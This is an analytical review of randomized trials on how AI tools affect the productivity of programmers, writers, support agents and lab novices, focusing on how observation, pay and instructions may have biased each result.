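METR's second coding trial ran into trouble because developers were reluctant to give up AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, nearly all developers kept to their assignments, and tasks unexpectedly took 19% longer when they could use AI. Companies that gave AI coding tools to their own programmers have mostly found the opposite. METR's developers recorded their screens for researchers, while some programmers in the company experiments may not have known they were being studied.

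### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. The developers' tasks included bug fixes and new features, split into pieces of two hours or less where possible. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any AI tool, or none if they didn't think it would help. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

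To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The constants α, β and δ come from the data, and ε is the part of the time that the equation leaves unexplained. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase means that β is about 0.17. The forecast is there to allow for some tasks being bigger than others. This mattered, because the tasks in the AI arm happened to be slightly bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Comparing the raw averages would have given a slowdown of 34%.

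The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. An observer effect could explain the whole slowdown only if it made AI tasks take about 19% longer relative to the others.

The result differed from what the developers and outside experts had predicted. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The 34 economists METR asked predicted an average saving of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted an average of 38%.

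The developers did most of this work in February and March 2025, before coding agents became common. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by experts on code they knew well. METR's late-2025 trial found weak evidence of a speed-up.

### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks.

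| Their verdict | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear | Overuse of AI because of the study; unrepresentative tasks; doing more than the task required; the order of tasks; who agreed to take part; choosing ease over speed; poorer first submissions; below-average skill with AI; waiting for the AI; not getting the best out of the AI |
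| Probably did not contribute | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or leaving the AI unused; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

Becker and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to separately test the many explanations they list for its result. Most of these explanations concern the AI, the code or the developers' skills, and only a few describe behaviour that the study itself might have caused. They discuss screen recording and pay elsewhere in the paper, but don't list either as an explanation.

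### Overuse of AI

The entry closest to a pure observer effect is overuse of AI because of the study. METR had told developers to use AI as much or as little as they found helpful. In principle this limits overuse, because a developer who notices AI slowing her down can stop using it. But several developers said that taking part sometimes led them to use AI unproductively.

At the end of the study, developers described their use of AI as normal, as experimenting, or as using as much AI as possible. In their overview of the evidence, Becker and colleagues call the slowdown similar for normal use and overuse, but in the chart caption they call it greater for developers who experimented or used as much AI as possible. Either way, developers who used AI as normal seem to have been slower too, so overuse probably can't explain the whole slowdown. It could still explain part of it, but 16 people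 in three groups are too few to tell how much.

If overuse had been a passing reaction to joining a study, the slowdown should have shrunk as developers settled in. Becker and colleagues found about the same slowdown when they excluded up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did. This is evidence against short-lived excitement, but not against a lasting belief among developers that METR wanted them to use the AI.

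The developers might also have overused AI even outside a study, because they thought it saved them time. In that case the lost time is a real effect of access to AI and belongs in the estimate. METR found that 69% of developers kept using Cursor after the study ended, when they no longer had a reason to please the researchers.

### Recording, pay and instructions

Becker and colleagues report that developers said recording their screens, keeping notes and working in Cursor did not significantly affect their work. This is weak evidence, since the same developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by nearly 40 percentage points. One developer's remark that he spent time on Twitter while waiting for the AI is more telling, because recording evidently hadn't made him hide an ordinary habit.

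If recording discouraged idling, it probably saved more time on AI tasks, where developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI. The trial would then have understated the slowdown.

Becker and colleagues used the recordings to check the data. Developers reported their own times, so anyone who wanted AI to look good could have rounded them down. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% using the reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings. After excluding one developer for widespread cheating, they found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, at least once apparently by accident. Such contamination may have been rare partly because being recorded made it harder for developers to break the rule.

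Becker and colleagues expect that the pay of $150 an hour did little beyond encouraging people to take part, but they report no test of this. Developers paid by the hour can experiment with AI without losing income, because they are paid even for failed attempts. One developer wasted at least an hour on a failed attempt with AI before solving the problem by hand. These projects weren't the developers' full-time jobs, so he might have given up sooner outside the study. Pay could therefore have lengthened AI tasks more than no-AI tasks, although nothing in the data shows that it did.

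The instructions also contained hints about what METR might expect. Two of their three examples of useful notes imply that AI is helpful: Cursor writes most of the code from one simple prompt, and a developer finds it tough to work without AI. In the third, Cursor makes an unwanted edit that wastes 30 minutes. METR also trained developers in Cursor but gave no equivalent training in working without AI. Such hints and training would normally make AI look better, so they could have contributed to the slowdown only by encouraging developers to overuse it.

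Developers could do their tasks in any order, and someone who did the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, would have made the AI tasks look slow. None of them reported doing this, but METR did not see their whole working day and could not rule it out. Some developers also did more than a task required when they had AI. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI tasks, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). The slowdown was smaller among those who said they had done more than required, which suggests that the extra work did not cause it.

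Of the reactions that METR considered, overuse of AI is the most plausible source of bias, and it would exaggerate the slowdown. If participants had worked faster with AI to make it look good, that would have hidden part of the slowdown.

### Company experiments with less visible observation

The largest experiments on AI and programming took place inside companies. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three of them, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (proposals to merge finished work into the main program) a developer completed per week. The companies' software logs pull requests automatically, and developers did not have to time themselves or list their tasks in advance.

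Microsoft's experiment began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers. Those in the AI arm got an email that invited them to sign up for Copilot and described it as a tool for enhancing productivity. Those in the no-AI arm heard nothing, even when they later got access. Many of them probably didn't know there was an experiment, so they had little reason to compete with the AI arm or to resent it. But as AI coding tools became better known, developers in the no-AI arm began asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the experiment earlier than planned.

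The other two companies were less discreet. Accenture gave the AI arm a training session on Copilot and its potential benefits, and asked managers to encourage their staff to use it. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all its developers to use Copilot but randomized the order, so that some teams got it six weeks before others.

Cui and colleagues pooled the three experiments and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3%. That gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero.

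These figures are for developers who used Copilot, and many of those offered it did not. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's AI arm signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. To estimate the effect on users, Cui and colleagues essentially divide the difference in output between the arms by the difference in uptake. In an appendix to the published version, they also report results by assigned group for the weeks before the no-AI arm got access. Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests (standard error 3.8%). Dividing this by the average uptake gap of about 18 percentage points gives an effect of 22% on users.

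The division is valid only if the offer of Copilot affects output solely through people using it, and an observer effect would break that assumption. Suppose the email made everyone in the AI arm of the Microsoft trial work harder and raised their output by 1%, whether or not they signed up. The estimate for users would then rise by 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6 percentage points. The headline figure is less sensitive because it gives more weight to weeks with a large gap in uptake. One email also seems unlikely to make anyone work harder for months.

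Encouragement from a manager is a more serious possibility. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers at Accenture may have used Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers, while those at Microsoft were freer to adopt it because they expected to benefit. They think this could be one reason the estimated effect was larger at Microsoft. If so, the wish to satisfy managers affected the results much as experimenter demand would, even though no researcher was present.

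Automatic logs are also a vaguer measure than the time a task takes. Becker and colleagues point out that developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Logs can miss problems that appear later, too. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, data that the company Faros collected from 22,000 developers showed lasting gains for individuals. But code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

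The companies ran these experiments to make business decisions, and nobody registered an analysis plan in advance. Accenture also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. That experiment's estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37%, and including it would lower the pooled figure from 26% to 21%.

### Other mixes of visibility, task and pay

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do the same programming task, half with three AI features switched on and half with them off. All the engineers were trained in the features before learning which group they were in, so the training could not favour either group. Task time, measured from logs of the code editor and related tools, averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority and hours spent coding, Paradis and colleagues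 estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase.

The engineers in Google's trial knew which arm they were in, and those in the arm without AI had to turn off AI features they could normally use. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools. A separate team recruited the participants, who may still have wanted their colleagues' tools to do well.

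The most conspicuous study was an early one, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server. The job advert called Copilot an "AI driven productivity tool" and said that some people would work without it. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

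Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150 minutes. A developer who took the average time earned $80 with Copilot and $20 without it. Both arms therefore had a strong reason to hurry at first, but pay stopped falling after 150 minutes, so the slowest developers no longer had a financial reason to hurry. All four developers who took more than 300 minutes were in the no-AI arm. They might have been discouraged or stuck, and Peng and colleagues say the result remains without them. The average times also exclude people who never finished the task.

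*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) recruited volunteers to work from home, with a signed book as a reward. Of the 449 who signed up, 151 completed a task. In the first phase, developers who used AI had a 31% shorter median time than those who didn't. To reduce the temptation to break the rules, the study let developers work with or without AI as they preferred, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of those who did had to estimate their working time afterwards. Only the second phase was a randomized trial. It tested whether other developers, all working without AI, found AI-assisted code easier or harder to extend. There was no significant difference.

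### How fast people feel and how fast they are

The developers in METR's trial never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to correct their belief that AI had sped them up. Working with AI may also feel faster because it is less tiring. Some developers said it took less effort, and one said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems.

Their forecasts were not worthless, though. On the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, AI did not slow them down.

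Participants can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In the study by Peng and colleagues, participants estimated that Copilot raised productivity by 35%. That would reduce the time per task by only 26%, but the measured reduction was 55.8%. Participants in the no-AI arm, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also guessed 35% on average. People apparently learned little about how much Copilot helped from using it for an hour or so, so their answers may mostly reflect what they expected of such a tool.

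Borg and colleagues mention another trial, in which Butler and colleagues studied 51 developers at a multinational company. Data from the developers' computers showed no statistically significant effect of Copilot, though the estimated effects were medium to large for most measures. In surveys and diaries, 84% of the developers reported positive changes in their daily work. In Borg and colleagues' own study, the six people who felt most productive had all used AI, but Borg and colleagues warn that belief in AI may have influenced the ratings.

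### Could visibility explain the different results?

| Trial | What participants knew | Outcome | Incentive | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Topic and arm; they recorded their screens | Reported time on their own tasks | $150 an hour | 19% more time |
| Cui and colleagues | AI arm invited to use Copilot; Microsoft's no-AI arm told nothing | Logged pull requests | Ordinary job | 26% more pull requests among users |
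| Paradis and colleagues | Topic and arm | Logged time on a set task | Training in the AI tools | About 21% less time |
| Peng and colleagues | Topic, name of the tool and arm | Logged time on a set task | $20 to $160, depending on speed | 56% less time |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | Topic and whether to use AI | Logged or estimated time on a set task | Signed book | 31% less time (not randomized) |

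Knowing about the study cannot by itself explain the pattern. The freelancers hired by Peng and colleagues knew what was being studied and which arm they were in, as METR's developers did, yet they had the largest gain. Screen recording is a more plausible explanation, since METR's trial is the only one in the table that relied on it. But METR's trial is also the only one in which experts spent a couple of hours at a time on tasks from projects they had known for years.

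Some evidence supports experience as an explanation. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently increased their output by 27% to 39% with Copilot, depending on the measure, and longer-serving developers by 8% to 13%, although chance could explain the difference. METR's developers were slowed down more on types of task they knew well. Both comparisons are within a single trial, so differences in visibility between trials can't have produced them. Better tools don't explain the difference between the trials' results, because METR's developers had more capable AI than Copilot users had in 2022 and still did worse.

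Part of the disagreement comes from units. If developers spend the same hours coding, 26% more pull requests means about 21% less time on each, close to Google's figure. But METR's 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, while the 26% is the effect on people who chose to use it. The estimate most comparable to METR's is the effect of being offered Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture. Cui and colleagues put it at 4.7% more pull requests, with a standard error of 3.6%, so the gain might be zero. The size of METR's slowdown is also uncertain.

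One difference does fit the idea that a visible study makes people use AI more. In the company experiments, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, while in METR's labelled recordings, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. But METR's developers had volunteered for a study of AI tools, and the tools were much more capable by 2025, so these developers might have used AI just as often unobserved.

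The trials in the table differ in their tools, tasks, participants, incentives and outcomes, as well as in how visible the observation was. Five results are too few to separate the effects of so many differences. To measure the effect of recording, researchers would have to randomly assign it among similar developers doing similar work, and none of these trials did.

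## Writing and office-work trials

Unlike the coding trials, a few experiments on writing and office work have varied something close to observation, such as who grades the work or whether anyone can see that a participant relied on AI.

Writing also gives people more room to react to being observed than programming does. Tests can show whether code works, but the quality of a press release is a matter of opinion, so writers must guess what their reader wants. They can spend five minutes on it or an hour. Some feel that letting a chatbot write for them is a kind of cheating, and they may use it less, or hide that they use it, if they think someone will notice.

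### Who reads the work and what they can see

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 everyday photographs. They told about half the participants that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Participants didn't know that others had a different kind of grader. A caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus.

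People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94) than people who expected a human grader. For a given length, their captions were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the grading method. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which Almog and colleagues detected mainly by checking for pasted text. Expecting a human reader seems to make people more careful and less inclined to get secret help. Telling participants that a machine will grade their essays may therefore increase contamination in a trial's no-AI arm. Everyone in this experiment expected a grade, so it can't show how people write when nobody will judge the result.

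People may rely less on AI when others can see how much they rely on it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback could win them a contract extension. Workers followed the recommendations less often, and performed worse, when the evaluator could see their reliance on the AI. They feared that relying on it heavily would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

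Although the task was sorting images rather than writing, the same worry could lead participants in the AI arm of any trial to use the AI less if researchers read the chat logs. The trial would then understate how much AI helps people who use it in private. The effect is probably weaker when the researchers reading the logs have no say over participants' next contracts.

### ChatGPT and professional writing in 2023

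*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) is the early reference point for writing trials. Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it for the second task. The others signed up for Overleaf, a text editor they didn't need, so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up for something.

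Participants received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their grades, and earned $17 an hour on average. Three experienced professionals from the participant's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing which arm it came from.

On the second task, people in the no-AI arm took 27 minutes on average. Those in the AI arm took 11 minutes less (about 40%), and their average grade was 4.5, compared with 3.8 in the no-AI arm. Participants reported these times themselves, but software that saved a copy of their text every minute gave very similar results.

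Noy and Zhang also randomly varied how they paid people. For 80% of participants, the bonus was either $1 per grade point, or that plus $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The effects on time and grades were almost identical under both schemes, so people with ChatGPT probably didn't save time just because a mediocre text paid nearly as well as a good one. The remaining 20% had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. ChatGPT raised their grades by 0.33 standard deviations, roughly as much as for everyone else, but this group was too small to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had no effect. The fixed time may also have been harder on people without ChatGPT, who would normally have taken nearly twice that long.

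All these schemes rewarded participants for a good grade from a stranger. Noy and Zhang point out that office workers usually respond to the prospect of promotion or dismissal, which may encourage them to be seen making an effort or to develop a personal style, both of which make ChatGPT less useful. An anonymous online trial lacks this more important audience, so it may overstate the time people would save in front of their boss. The usual concern about observer effects is the reverse, that a trial adds an audience that ordinary work lacks.

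Most people in the AI arm did little work on the text after ChatGPT wrote it. A third said they submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. People who edited for longer did not get better grades, and ChatGPT's raw output scored as well as the texts people submitted with its help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this "passive pasting" and suggests it explains much of why AI narrows the gap between weak and strong writers in simple tasks.

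Because extra effort added so little to ChatGPT's text, observation may have mattered mostly in the group without ChatGPT. If being in a study made that group spend longer polishing their writing, the trial understates how much ChatGPT improves quality and overstates how much time it saves.

People in the no-AI arm showed little sign of resenting missing out on ChatGPT. Only 6% of them dropped out, compared with 11% of the AI arm. Between 10% and 20% of the no-AI arm used ChatGPT anyway, which is why Noy and Zhang call their estimates lower bounds on the effect of using it. Two months later, 42% of the AI arm and 27% of the no-AI arm said they had used ChatGPT at work in the past week. This suggests that people found it useful and weren't just using it to please the researchers, although they were reporting to the same researchers.

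### Rewards for originality

People use AI differently depending on what their bonus rewards. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran one trial in which 200 people wrote a short story and another in which 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a camera. They randomly assigned people to write with or without an AI assistant, and to earn a bonus for either originality or technical quality. Among those with AI, people rewarded for originality copied less of its text into their final version. Their texts also differed more from one another, although in the smaller short-story trial this difference could be due to chance. They still used the AI, and in the short-story trial they spent up to 50% more time writing prompts.

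Participants may have been responding to what the researchers said they wanted (experimenter demand) as well as to the bonus. The instructions asked people in the originality group to imagine a competition with thousands of entries and to be as creative as possible, but asked the others to imagine trying to get an A in a writing class.

AI saved much less time here than in Noy and Zhang's trial. People took 18.6 minutes to write the story with AI and 20.6 minutes without it, a difference of about 10%. Jo and Raghavan suggest that the bonuses discouraged people from using AI to finish early, and that reading and revising the AI's text took time. People also had only 20 minutes to write, plus up to five more to fix the length, so the no-AI arm couldn't have taken much longer.

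Monitoring may also have contributed. The software kept participants in full-screen mode, blocked pasting from other windows, and tracked their mouse and keyboard. After several warnings, it discarded the work of anyone who was inactive too often. Nobody could submit a story in under five minutes. Both arms had the same rules, but the rules mattered more to someone whose AI had produced a complete story in the first minute and who then had to stay active until they could submit it.

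### Warning writers about AI detection

In Tabach's experiment with opinion pieces, 12 of the 21 writers saw a yellow notice saying that an AI detection tool would analyse their text and that their score would go into the research data. The notice appeared before each task and again before they submitted. It didn't mention a penalty or explain what the tool looks for.

Warned writers spent about a fifth longer on each task (an average of 693 seconds, against 571 for unwarned writers) and had slightly longer conversations with the chatbot (3.0 turns against 2.4), but they copied its text almost as closely as unwarned writers did. A few warned writers did not use the chatbot on at least one task. Tabach concludes that the warning made some people use the chatbot more intensively and others abandon it.

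If scrutiny adds a fifth to the time people spend writing with AI, it would have raised the time with ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's trial from 16 minutes to about 19. The saving would then have fallen from about 40% to 29%, assuming scrutiny did not also slow the people working without ChatGPT. Tabach's experiment had no arm without AI, so it can't show whether scrutiny slows people who write without it.

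In the second half of the experiment, 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54% of the 1,999 comparisons. Tabach calculates that chance would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand experiments. But the calculation treats every comparison as independent, and all of them involved the same 41 texts.

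One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose this person's two texts about 75% of the time. Without this writer, the overall figure falls to 52%. Even if the remaining comparisons were independent, the p-value would be about 0.07, so the result depends heavily on this one person.

The evidence on how the writers behaved is even weaker. Tabach assigned 21 people to groups by alternating rather than at random, and considers that sample too small for statistical tests. The data exclude people who did not finish, and those people may have differed between the groups.

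A warning might have a much larger effect if it is backed by penalties. Tabach cites research on medical students whose plagiarism rate fell from 21% to 2% after detection software and penalties were introduced. In a University of Botswana study of warning students about such software, the rate fell only from 20.5% to 16.2%. These were different students in different places, so the penalties may not explain the whole gap.

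### Measuring effort through the eyes

Time is a crude measure of effort, because people may not be concentrating for all of it. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial (NCT06511102) designed to measure effort more directly. The plan is for 160 students at Heidelberg University to write an argumentative essay, half of them with ChatGPT and half with a basic text editor in the same part of the screen.

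The instructions ask students to treat the essay as homework for a writing class. The recommended time is 30 minutes, but there is no limit, and students are promised a score, the class average and feedback from instructors. Students with ChatGPT also read that they can use it however they like without losing marks, which should make using it feel less like cheating.

The main measure of effort is how much students' pupils widen from a resting baseline, because pupils widen when people think hard. Students also wear a cap that measures changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and afterwards they rate how hard they had to work. Pupil size is much harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. However, pupils also widen when people are nervous, and writing an essay in a laboratory while wearing sensors could make students nervous.

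The protocol includes measures against some observer effects. Students don't learn that there is another arm or that the study is a randomized trial. Chen and colleagues want to avoid social desirability bias, in which students who knew they were in the AI arm might act as they thought the experimenter expected. Students work alone in a quiet room and answer most background questions, including how often they use ChatGPT, after the essay so that the questions don't influence it. Software scores the essays, and the analyst doesn't know who was in which arm, but the experimenters do because they set up the screens.

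Keeping students unaware of the AI arm is a good defence against rivalry and demoralization, because they can't compete with an arm they have never heard of or resent being left out of it. The protection may be incomplete, since the consent process includes a sheet that explains the study's aim. Chen and colleagues plan to exclude anyone who accidentally finds out about their assignment. These exclusions could bias the result if they are more common in one arm, and they conflict with counting everyone in the arm they were assigned to.

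The trial also can't show how the equipment affects people, because everyone wears the cap and the questionnaires have no question about what students thought the study was about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not behave as they would in real life. No results appear to have been published yet.

### Roll-outs and diaries at work

Companies often give a new tool to some staff before others, which lets researchers compare those who have it with those still waiting. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents in this way. With an AI assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents became faster and did better work, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests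 that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

Support companies commonly track how many issues their agents resolve, so a study that uses these counts adds little observation to an ordinary working day. Agents don't have to record their screens or promise to avoid AI. They may still be excited about a new tool or feel pressure from managers to use it, but that would be true of most new software at work. The comparison is weaker if the company doesn't randomize the rollout order, because it may give the tool first to the teams most likely to do well with it.

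*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) combined experiments with studies that lacked random assignment and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%. It found some evidence that gains were larger in the experiments. Observer effects could explain this difference if taking part in an experiment makes AI look better than it is, but the choice of tasks could explain it equally well. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT, because the tasks could be described in a short prompt and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company.

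Observation was much harder to ignore in *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2025), the GitHub Copilot trial that found no significant effect in data from developers' computers. Three of its four authors work at Microsoft. For three weeks, developers who were new to Copilot either used it or went without AI coding tools. Every day, both groups got a message asking them to describe their work and rate their productivity. Developers with Copilot also wrote about how they had used AI, while those without it wrote about how they might have used AI if allowed.

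The diary was therefore part of what each arm received. One arm had Copilot and a daily reminder to use it, and the other had no Copilot and a daily reminder of what it might have done. The reminders could have increased use in the AI arm and made the other arm resentful or tempted to use AI anyway. A quarter of the no-AI arm admitted to trying AI tools, although nothing shows that the diary was the reason. A quarter of the AI arm never used the tools, so any effect of the reminders on use must have been limited.

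Developers in the AI arm liked AI coding tools more after the three weeks, with their average rating rising from 2.7 to 3.6. Butler and colleagues excluded people who had broken the rules, so this figure doesn't cover everyone assigned to Copilot. Developers also became more likely to agree that they had a unique set of technical skills, but the average rose from 4.2 to 4.5 in both arms, so Copilot can't have been the cause. Butler and colleagues suggest that news about AI had made developers surer of their own worth. Writing about their work every day for three weeks might have had the same effect. Without a no-AI arm for comparison, readers would probably have credited Copilot with the rise.

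## Biology trials that estimate misuse risk

Trials that estimate the risk of biological misuse may mislead because of observer effects, and also because volunteers stand in for attackers. In one recent trial, AI made little measurable difference to beginners working in a laboratory, but in another it made beginners several times more accurate on questions they answered at a computer.

### The Active Site trial

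Hong and colleagues gave 153 beginners five laboratory tasks to attempt over 39 four-hour sessions. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. Three of the tasks form the core of a workflow for producing a virus, although participants used only low-risk materials. The researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial began.

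| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
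| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and extra effort by two people in the no-AI arm could have changed which arm had more successes.

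The AI arm had its clearest advantage in growing cells, where its success rate was higher and participants succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates is suggestive at best, with a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A model that pooled all five tasks estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added that analysis because so few people had succeeded.

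### Signs of observer effects in the trial

All participants took the chatbot course before random assignment, so both arms had the same training, but half then couldn't use the tool they had practiced with. This was probably the part of the design most likely to encourage resentful demoralization.

The researchers tracked computer use in both arms with Veriato, a commercial program for monitoring users, and a browser extension that logs time spent on websites. According to Active Site, trained safety officers also oversaw participants continuously. Because everyone was observed, the trial can't show how observation affected participants. Participants used pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf" during study activities, which may have made the scrutiny feel less personal.

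The arms worked in separate rooms, so people without AI couldn't read a neighbour's chatbot answers or see how fast the other arm was progressing. This should have weakened envy and rivalry. But if the mood in the no-AI room became gloomy or competitive, it would have affected many participants at once, and the usual margins of error don't allow for that because they treat participants as independent.

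Hong and colleagues report that nearly all other staff, like the assessors, did not know which arm each participant was in. But anyone who supervised a room for long would have had a good chance of noticing whether participants had chatbots on their screens. The blinding was therefore probably more secure for scoring than for daily contact with participants.

The pay is harder to interpret because Hong and colleagues gave a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which could mean succeeding at the tasks or simply attending until the end. A bonus for success would have given both arms a reason to try hard, while one for attendance would have kept discouraged participants in the room without giving them a reason to work.

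Attendance was almost identical in the two arms, with 12 people in the no-AI arm and 13 in the AI arm leaving early or missing too many sessions. Being denied AI evidently did not make people quit the trial, but some demoralized students might have kept attending because they were paid.

The best evidence on morale comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Participants filled it in daily for each task they had worked on, and the researchers averaged the answers by week.

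| Average rating | No-AI arm, week 1 | No-AI arm, week 8 | AI arm, week 1 | AI arm, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Own performance | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Frustration fell in both arms, which is not what we would expect if people without AI had grown steadily more resentful. Effort was the same in both arms in the first week and slightly higher in the arm without AI in the last. Individual scores had a standard deviation of nearly two points. If about 65 people in each arm answered in week 8, the 95% interval for that week's difference in effort runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.0 points, so the data are compatible with no rivalry or with a moderate amount of it.

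The two arms could also have given similar effort ratings despite behaving differently. In its standard wording, the questionnaire asks how hard people had to work to achieve what they did, and AI may reduce the work a task requires. People without AI might therefore have tried less hard but given the same rating as people with AI, because their task was harder.

Hong and colleagues also describe the performance ratings as similar, but the gap of 0.8 points in the first week is unlikely to be chance if most people answered. The gap is hard to interpret because a high number means poor performance on the standard form, and the published table doesn't show whether that was true here. If a high number meant good performance, people with AI may have felt more successful because they were enthusiastic or because they were ahead. Half of them had passed the warm-up task, which was measuring small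 volumes, after two days, while the no-AI arm took three days to reach the same share.

Participants took the baseline survey in the fifth session, when they already knew their arm. This makes it a weaker measure of what they expected before randomization, but also an unplanned test of whether being denied AI hurt morale. Because randomization made the arms similar, a loss of confidence in the no-AI arm should have appeared as a difference between them. On a five-point scale of general confidence in their own abilities, the no-AI arm averaged 3.8 and the AI arm 3.9.

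Between weeks 2 and 8, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the AI's limitations, since workload was similar in both arms. That is plausible for the AI arm, although early enthusiasm may also have worn off. People in the no-AI arm couldn't test their beliefs by using AI, and after weeks of failed attempts they could easily have imagined that it would have solved the problem. Any boost to performance from believing in AI was probably largest near the start, but the survey can't show whether belief changed anyone's results.

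Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Anyone trying to please the researchers by praising AI would presumably have answered differently. Some participants in the AI arm hardly used the AI, so there is little sign that they all felt obliged to use it.

Contamination seems to have been minor. Of the 76 people in the no-AI arm, 65 said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. The true number of users could be higher, because people may not admit to breaking a rule when the researchers who set it are paying them. But if the four who reported using AI had all received the full 13.5-point advantage in growing cells, the no-AI arm's success rate would have risen by only 0.7 points, or by 2 points if the seven who didn't answer had used AI as well. Excluding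 the four did not change any conclusion.

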